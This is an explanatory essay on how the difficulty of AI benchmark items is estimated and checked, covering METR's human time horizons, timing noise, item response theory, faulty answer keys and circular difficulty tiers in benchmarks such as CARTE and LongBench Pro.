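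The fitted curve cannot reverse direction, so it would also show a flat stretch if tasks that take people 30 minutes were slightly easier for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Plotting the individual tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian do, helps show whether the curve has smoothed over such a reversal.

A difficulty label can be judged on two properties. Predictiveness is how well the label forecasts success, and comparability is whether equal steps in the label mean equal steps in difficulty. In METR's suite, human time is predictive overall but only weakly predictive between 2 and 30 minutes, so steps in that range are hard to compare with steps elsewhere. This problem would not show up in a single R² for the whole suite.

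### Tasks that depart from the curve

Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty for models. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate near 50% can therefore include many tasks that a model can do reliably and many that it cannot do at all.

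Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. When models attempted a task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on human time and luck. Different models also tend to pass the same tasks. The average correlation was about 0.73 in the first study, partly because models all tend to pass short tasks.

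In 2026 a researcher who had access to METR's task data tried to find out which features make a task easier or harder for models than its human time predicts. For each HCAST and RE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 went into the task environment and judged about 25 features, mostly yes-or-no questions such as whether an agent could cheaply check its own score or whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared the features with the departure

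departure = actual success rate − success rate predicted by the model's curve

averaged over four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

The three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only one of the other features, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

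The researcher still believes that some kinds of task suit models better and attributes the result mainly to the limits of the data and the method. All the tasks are technical work with automatic scoring, so they may not differ enough from one another, and nobody checked GPT-5.4's judgments thoroughly. The analysis also has little room to detect gains on tasks where predicted success is already high. With a horizon of five hours and a slope of 1, for example, the curve predicts 95% success on a 15-minute task, so no feature could raise success on it by more than 5 points.

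Errors in the human times could also hide a real effect, or create a departure from the curve that no feature of the task explains. Suppose a model's horizon is three hours, and a task that takes people three hours is labeled as one hour. With a slope of 1, the curve predicts 75% success, but the model succeeds half the time, a departure of −25 points. The wrong label also makes every other model look worse than expected on that task, so a departure shared across models can still come from a timing error.

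In an earlier test, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Human time therefore leaves out something that affects model performance, but the 2026 analysis could not identify the particular features responsible.

### How much timing errors flatten the curve

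METR measured the noise in its labels by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing time estimates with how long people later took. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts makes a label more precise.

Noise of this kind flattens the curve as mislabelled items do. The slope shrinks by roughly the factor

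V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true times and N is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the true times have a standard deviation of 1.7 in natural logarithms, which is plausible for tasks ranging from a minute to 30 hours. METR's figures for the errors are 0.78 for a single attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. If every label came from one attempt, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.83. If every label were an estimate, it would appear as about 0.72.

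Ordinary timing errors should therefore reduce the slope of METR's curve without making it flat. To halve the slope, the errors would have to vary as much as the true times, which would leave 20% of the labels off by more than a factor of nine. Noise of the same size at every task length also poorly explains a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, since it would flatten the rest of the curve too.

ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as times usually vary between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time it takes for the best horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

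ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. Doing so would shorten the time labels of hard tasks in particular, bringing them closer to those of easy tasks. Models' success would then seem to fall more steeply with task length than it really does, and the doubling time could change too.

### Near-saturation of the suite

METR's main difficulty in 2026 has been a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This version, 1.1, gave narrower confidence intervals for recent models. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated.

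Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

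A rough calculation shows why. Suppose all 31 of the longest tasks took people 12 hours and the slope were 1. A model with a 12-hour horizon would pass about 15 or 16 of them, one with a 24-hour horizon about 21, and one with a 48-hour horizon about 25. Each doubling of the horizon adds only four or five passes, and chance could easily change the count by three. With a slope of 0.6, the first doubling would add about three.

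The labels are still informative here. Weaker models fail long tasks more often than short ones, and Nguyen and Fithian's estimated difficulty keeps rising with human time beyond 30 minutes. The strongest models pass most of the suite. Adding longer tasks would help with that, but would not fix the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Near the top of the suite, the horizon also depends more on how METR fits the curve. METR's March 2026 note compares several sources of uncertainty.

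| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Included in its confidence interval |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0% to 50% |
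| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5% to 10% for others | Lower for most recent models |

Until March 2026, METR's fitting method also mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The effect of the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 always solved two RE-Bench problems that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved in none or a quarter of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere, which both count against a leak. METR cited the result as an example of how much a few tasks can change a model's time horizon.

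### Why failing short tasks can raise the horizon

A strong model's failures on very short tasks can raise its estimated 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

This happens because one slope has to fit the whole curve. With a 12-hour horizon, the chance of failing a one-minute task is 0.14% if the slope is 1 and 1.9% if it is 0.6. A few failures on such tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which can move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper. The two horizons imply that the slope rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

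METR (2026) pointed out in January that a model can improve on its hardest tasks and still get a lower 80% horizon, because the extra passes also make the slope of the curve shallower.

So a low fitted slope for a strong model does not necessarily mean that the labels are poor. It could also come from a few broken short tasks that the model is bound to fail, or from occasional mistakes on tasks the model can do. Comparing the fitted curve with the actual success rate in each range of task lengths would show the difference. If the labels were poor, success rates would change little across the whole range. If a few short tasks were the cause, success rates would fall normally among the longer tasks, with some unexpected failures among the short ones.

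### Longer tasks and estimated times

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results from a new task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered version 1.1 unreliable.

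Human time is harder to measure for longer tasks, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and many may fail or give up. If an estimate of 100 hours is about as accurate as METR's earlier estimates, there is an 80% chance that the true time is between about 25 and 400 hours. The estimate may well be less accurate, because METR could test its earlier ones only on tasks that someone had finished, and no task in version 1.1 was longer than 30 hours.

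Human time may be a poor guide to the difficulty of open-ended tasks, because success on them may depend more on judgment than on the amount of work. In one such task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Human time has proved a weak predictor of models' success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 study in which METR found a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of work tasks.

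Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range. It could level off for tasks that take people between a day and a week, then climb steeply. A small improvement could then make a model seem to leap from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon. METR's usual curve cannot show such a plateau because it assumes a straight line. Plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time could show it, if there are enough long tasks and people have actually timed them.

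## Difficulty estimated from the models' own results

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no human results. Authors can instead run many models on the items and estimate each item's difficulty from which models pass it. This estimates difficulty for models directly, which matters because they can struggle with tasks that people find easy, as in OSWorld 2.0. The same results can also expose faulty items. But if authors put the items that models fail in a hard tier, those models will score badly on that tier whether or not the items are hard.

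### Estimating difficulty from a pass-fail table

In this small example, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The Rasch, or one-parameter, model is the simplest version of item response theory. It uses the logistic curve from the first section with a slope of 1 for every item. Researchers fit it by finding the abilities θ and difficulties b that make the results in the table most probable. If models A to D have abilities of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the best estimate of an item's difficulty is the value of b at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Item 4 has one pass, so its estimated difficulty is 1.4. At that value, the four models' chances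 of passing are 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05, which add up to 1. Items 3 and 5 get a difficulty of 0, and item 2 gets −1.4. Item 1 has no finite estimate because lowering b always improves the fit. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely.

If every model attempts every item the same number of times, the one-parameter version ranks items in the same order as their pass rates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* recommends IRT over average failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the models that pass or fail are. The one-parameter version accounts for this only when the table is incomplete. For example, suppose only models of ability 2 attempt one item, only models of ability −2 attempt another, and both groups pass half the time. The pass rates are the same, but the difficulties are 2 and −2.

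### Reversed items and wrong answer keys

Items 3 and 5 have the same pass rate, but the strongest models pass item 3 and the weakest pass item 5. Models A to D score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the other four items. C and D, which pass item 5, average 1.5, while A and B, which fail it, average 3.5.

A fuller version of the curve can represent this difference:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here each item has its own slope a, and g is a floor that accounts for guessing. Item 3 has a positive slope and item 5 a negative one. The floor is 0.2 for a question with five equally plausible options, and leaving it out makes hard questions look easier than they are. For example, if 37.5% of the models can solve such a question and the rest guess, about half of the models will pass it.

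A negative slope is a reason to check the stored answer. If that answer is wrong, strong models fail by answering correctly, while weaker models sometimes pass by giving the same wrong answer. Chance can also produce this pattern. If two of four models pass at random, they are the two weakest one time in six. If six of twelve pass at random, they are the six weakest one time in 924, so a benchmark with 1,000 such items would have about one with this pattern by chance.

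The grading rule can also cause stronger models to score lower on an item. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) estimates several abilities at once from 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions. Models with stronger general reasoning scored lower on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The scoring gives credit for refusing or failing to supply that knowledge, so the lower scores don't mean the answer key is wrong.

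Estimating a separate slope for every item requires results from many models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* covers 25 benchmarks, and for 21 of them the one-parameter version, in which all items share a slope, did better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The fits with separate slopes were unstable on the other four. But a shared slope cannot reveal reversed items, so authors who use one need another way to find them.

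A simple check is to count the pairs of models in which the stronger model does worse on the item. Item 5 has four such pairs out of six, and item 3 has none. The paper reports the average share of such pairs for each benchmark, which ranges from 4% on a 2024 mathematics competition to 26% on medical exam questions. Counting the pairs for each item would show which items to review first.

### Scales built from thousands of results

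*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early papers to put continuous difficulty scores on a range of benchmarks. Three of its six datasets use human records. For mathematics competitions, it used the percentage of students who solved each problem. For programming problems and chess puzzles, it used Glicko-2, a chess rating system that in effect treats each attempt as a match between a person and a problem, and allows for people improving over time. For the other three datasets, which are existing benchmarks in school mathematics, science and common sense, it fitted IRT to the results of thousands of language models. A high score therefore means that a problem was hard for people in the first three datasets, but hard for models in the rest.

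Kordi and colleagues, whose comparison of human and model difficulty is covered in the first section, estimated difficulty from models' results for all six of their datasets. They collected results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset from a public leaderboard, fitted the one-parameter version, and split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. Having this many models makes the estimates precise, but many entries on such leaderboards are variants of the same few models, as in AraLingBench.

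The difficulty estimates correlated most strongly with answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems (0.56), and with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K (0.49). Neither relationship held elsewhere. The correlation with the number of steps was −0.08 in MATH, and the correlation with answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Because these correlations change sign between datasets, answer length and number of steps are probably poor guides to how hard a question is for anyone.

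Kordi and colleagues also trained models on one difficulty group at a time. The gains were largest on neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. This suggests that items with similar estimated difficulty share something beyond their pass rates.

### CARTE: reviewing the questions that models miss

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used models' results both to set difficulty tiers and to find faulty questions. It tests knowledge of the 13 regions of metropolitan France. Each question has four possible answers and an "I don't know" option, which counts as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,354 questions from French documents. Two volunteers reviewed a quarter of them and judged 7.2% incorrect and 3.9% uncertain. Claude Opus 5 then screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as examples, which left 3,173 questions.

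Thirty-two open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters answered them all. The share of models that got a question right determined its tier.

| Models that were right | Tier | Questions before review | Questions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Easy | 808 | 808 |
| 40% to 80% | Medium | 1,393 | 1,387 |
| 10% to 40% | Hard | 782 | 937 |
| Under 10% | Sent for review | 190 | – |

The reviewers researched the 190 questions that more than 90% of models had missed. They rejected 41 (22%), usually because statistical sources conflicted or several answers were defensible. The other 149 went into the hard tier, along with six questions moved up from medium.

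The 22% is about three times the share the volunteers had judged incorrect, even though these questions had since been screened. Starting with the questions that nearly every model misses is therefore an efficient way to find faults.

Random guessing alone would explain fewer than half of the 190 questions sent to review. A question went to review if three or fewer models got it right. If every model picked one of the five options at random, that would happen about 9% of the time. Even if the models had guessed on all 972 questions that fewer than 40% of them got right, chance would send only about 90 to review. On many of the others, the models probably favoured the same wrong answer, which can happen because of a faulty answer key or a common misconception.

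The 10% cut-off misses some wrong answer keys. Suppose the stored answer is wrong, the 16 stronger models give the correct one, and the 16 weaker models answer at random. Four or more of the weaker models would match the stored answer about 40% of the time, and the question would then go into the hard tier without review. Counting the pairs of models in which the stronger one does worse would flag the question, because only weaker models would pass it.

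The model-based check also flags only questions that are too hard. A question whose wording gives away the answer would go into the easy tier. A second review of some questions that every model passed could find these questions.

### Why a fall among the same models proves nothing

Suppose ten models each have a 50% chance of passing any item, so no item is harder than another. Someone runs them on 1,000 items and labels those with seven or more passes easy and those with three or fewer hard. Each tier will have about 172 items, and the ten models will score about 74% on the easy tier and 26% on the hard one. This 48-point gap is due entirely to luck, and a new model with the same 50% chance will pass about half of each tier.

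Chance has less influence on difficulty estimates when they draw on more models. CARTE's 32 models averaged 56%. If the questions did not differ in difficulty and the models answered independently, fewer than 1% of questions would reach the 80% needed for the easy tier. In fact 25% did, so the questions do differ in difficulty for these models. But models trained on similar data share gaps and mistakes, so questions that are hard for these 32 may not be hard for others. Testing that requires held-out models, whose results did not help set the tiers.

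*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* used 12 models to estimate item difficulty on 21 benchmarks, then repeated each estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The correlation with the original estimates averaged at least 0.97 on every benchmark and never fell below 0.90. The paper concludes that 12 models are enough for stable estimates, but this is a weak test because each repeat still uses 11 of the same 12 models.

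However, each pair of estimates shares 11 models. If 12 models passed items at random, the correlation between the number of passes from all 12 and from any 11 would be

√(11/12) ≈ 0.96

A correlation above 0.9 is therefore no evidence that the estimated difficulties would apply to another model. A better test would be to split the 12 models into two groups of six, estimate difficulty separately from each group, and correlate the two sets of estimates. If the models passed at random, the two sets would be uncorrelated.

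### Held-out models

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues also tested three stronger models that were not used to set CARTE's tiers. The table gives accuracy without example questions in the prompt, the same setup used for the 32 models whose results set the tiers.

| Models | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 32 that set the tiers | 88.2% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99.5% | 92.2% | 68.5% |
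| GLM-5.3-Flash | 99.4% | 92.1% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 96.6% | 88.8% |

All three models did worse at each harder tier, and each tier has hundreds of questions, so chance cannot explain the declines. The labels therefore apply beyond the models whose results were used to set them. The test would be stronger with models less closely related to that original group, which included three earlier GLM models.

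Kordi and colleagues ran a similar check on the Qwen3 models, which were not part of their IRT estimates. Accuracy fell steadily across the ten difficulty groups. This test has the same weakness, because earlier Qwen models were probably on the leaderboard that supplied the results for those estimates.

Sorting questions by how often held-out models fail them also cannot separate hard questions from faulty ones. It puts questions with wrong answer keys in the hard tier, where any good model will fail them. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 11% of CARTE's hard questions, so its answers contradict a wrong key on at most about 11% of them. It may share some mistakes with Gemini 3 Flash, the older model that wrote the questions, and so pass some faulty ones.

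Authors can also test their tiers without running new models. For each model, they can sort the items into tiers using only the other models' results, excluding closely related models, and then measure that model's pass rate in each tier. In the example with random passes, every model would score about 50% in each tier.

### LongBench Pro: a different rule for each tier

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, set tiers in a way that produces some odd curves. Their benchmark has 1,500 English and Chinese tasks based on long documents. They tested 46 models and used 15 of them to set four tiers, with five models each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The rules apply in this order:

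1. An item is extreme if at most one of the five top models gets it right.
2. Of the remaining items, those that at most one middle model gets right are hard.
3. Of those still left, items that at most one bottom model gets right are moderate.
4. All other items are easy.

The scores below include partial credit and come from runs in which the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Group used to set tiers | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Extreme |
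|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top | 84.4 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bottom | 57.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | None | 71.8 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 26.3 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 19.7 |

Gemini's score is almost flat over the first three tiers and then drops by 30 points at the extreme tier. At least two top models got every item in the first three tiers right, and those tiers differ only in how the weaker models did. The drop largely results from how the extreme tier is defined, which is by the failures of five models, including Gemini.

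The weaker models do worst on moderate items. The rule for that tier selects items that the bottom models fail, while the rules for the hard and extreme tiers do not use the bottom models' results.

The 31 held-out models follow the same pattern. Nineteen score lower at every step from easy to extreme. Eleven score lower on moderate items than on extreme ones, and these are the only models with overall scores below 40. The labels therefore order the items sensibly for the stronger held-out models but not for the weakest.

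Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a fully correct answer in at least one of three attempts on only 10.7% of extreme items. They treat this as evidence that the benchmark leaves room for better models. But an item is labeled extreme only if at most one of the five top models answers it correctly, so those models could average no more than 20% on extreme items in the results that set the labels. A strong model outside those five would be a fairer test of how much room is left.

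### Problems that models write for each other

In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), language models create a benchmark and adjust its difficulty. One model, the teacher, writes a passage with an anomaly, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. Another, the orchestrator, checks that the problem is clear and fair, and a student model tries to solve it. If the student fails, the problem goes into the benchmark; otherwise, the teacher writes a harder version.

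Yoa and colleagues tested models on four successive versions of problems, called easy, hard, extreme and impossible. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the models' average accuracy fell from 83.9% on the easy version to 83.3%, 80.7% and then 70.9%. The researchers say that falls like this directly validate their definition of difficulty as the student's chance of failing.

The selection of problems could produce part of the fall. The analysis includes only problems that reached the last version, and a problem advanced only when the student solved the current one. Suppose rewriting did not make problems harder and the student had an 80% chance of solving each version. On the included problems, it would still have solved 100% of the first three versions and 80% of the last when the benchmark was built. Models that tend to pass and fail the same versions as the student would show some of the same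 drop.

The paper's comparison of the original problems with the final benchmark is better evidence. On the problems GPT-4o wrote, its accuracy fell from 94.3% on the original set to 72.4% on the final one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 91.7% to 72.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 93.4% to 72.4%. These models from other developers lost almost as much accuracy as GPT-4o, so the final problems are harder for them too.

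Some of these problems may still be hard only because their stored answers are wrong. If the orchestrator doesn't catch the error, the process keeps the problem because the student fails it. Yoa and colleagues had models review the problems for quality. GPT-4o approved only 38% of the problems made without the orchestrator, and all four models tested scored 4 to 8 points lower on that version than on the one made with it. GPT-4o approved 87% of the problems made with the orchestrator. If the other 13% were impossible to pass and the original problems had no faults, they would explain about 12 of the 22 points that GPT-4o lost. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved every problem, so the models' reviews don't show how many are faulty. Human review of a sample, as in CARTE, would give a better estimate.

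It is also odd that GPT-4o solves 72% of the final problems, since a problem is supposed to enter the benchmark when GPT-4o fails it. Some of the solved problems must have entered another way, for instance because the orchestrator rejected every harder version. GPT-4o may have failed others once by chance.

### Demand scales: labels that do not use pass rates

Authors can avoid circular tiers by labelling items from their content. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model used the rubrics to give each item from 63 tasks a level for each demand instead of a single difficulty rating.

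One rubric rates how much work an item takes, which helps separate bundled items from those that require deeper reasoning. Others rate how hard an item's answer is to guess and how unusual the item is, since a model is more likely to have seen a common item in training.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scales mainly by using them for prediction. They took results from 15 language models and trained a program to predict from an item's demand levels whether a given model would pass. It predicted better than programs trained on numerical representations of the item's text, and better than a language model trained for the purpose. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used in training. This is strong evidence for the scales, because neither the labels nor the predictions for a new benchmark depend on models' pass rates on it.

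Like the generated difficulty labels for terminal tasks, this method relies on a language model's judgment. But here each rubric covers one specific demand, and the predictions show whether the ratings are useful. The scales can miss difficulty that no rubric covers.

Demand levels and pass rates are more useful together than alone. If strong models fail an item with low demands on every scale, the answer key or the grader may be wrong. If weak models pass an item with high demands, its answer may have leaked or its test may be too lenient. CARTE's reviewers had only pass rates, so a question about an obscure local statistic and an easy question with a wrong key could look the same. A rating for the knowledge each question requires would have helped them decide which to check first.
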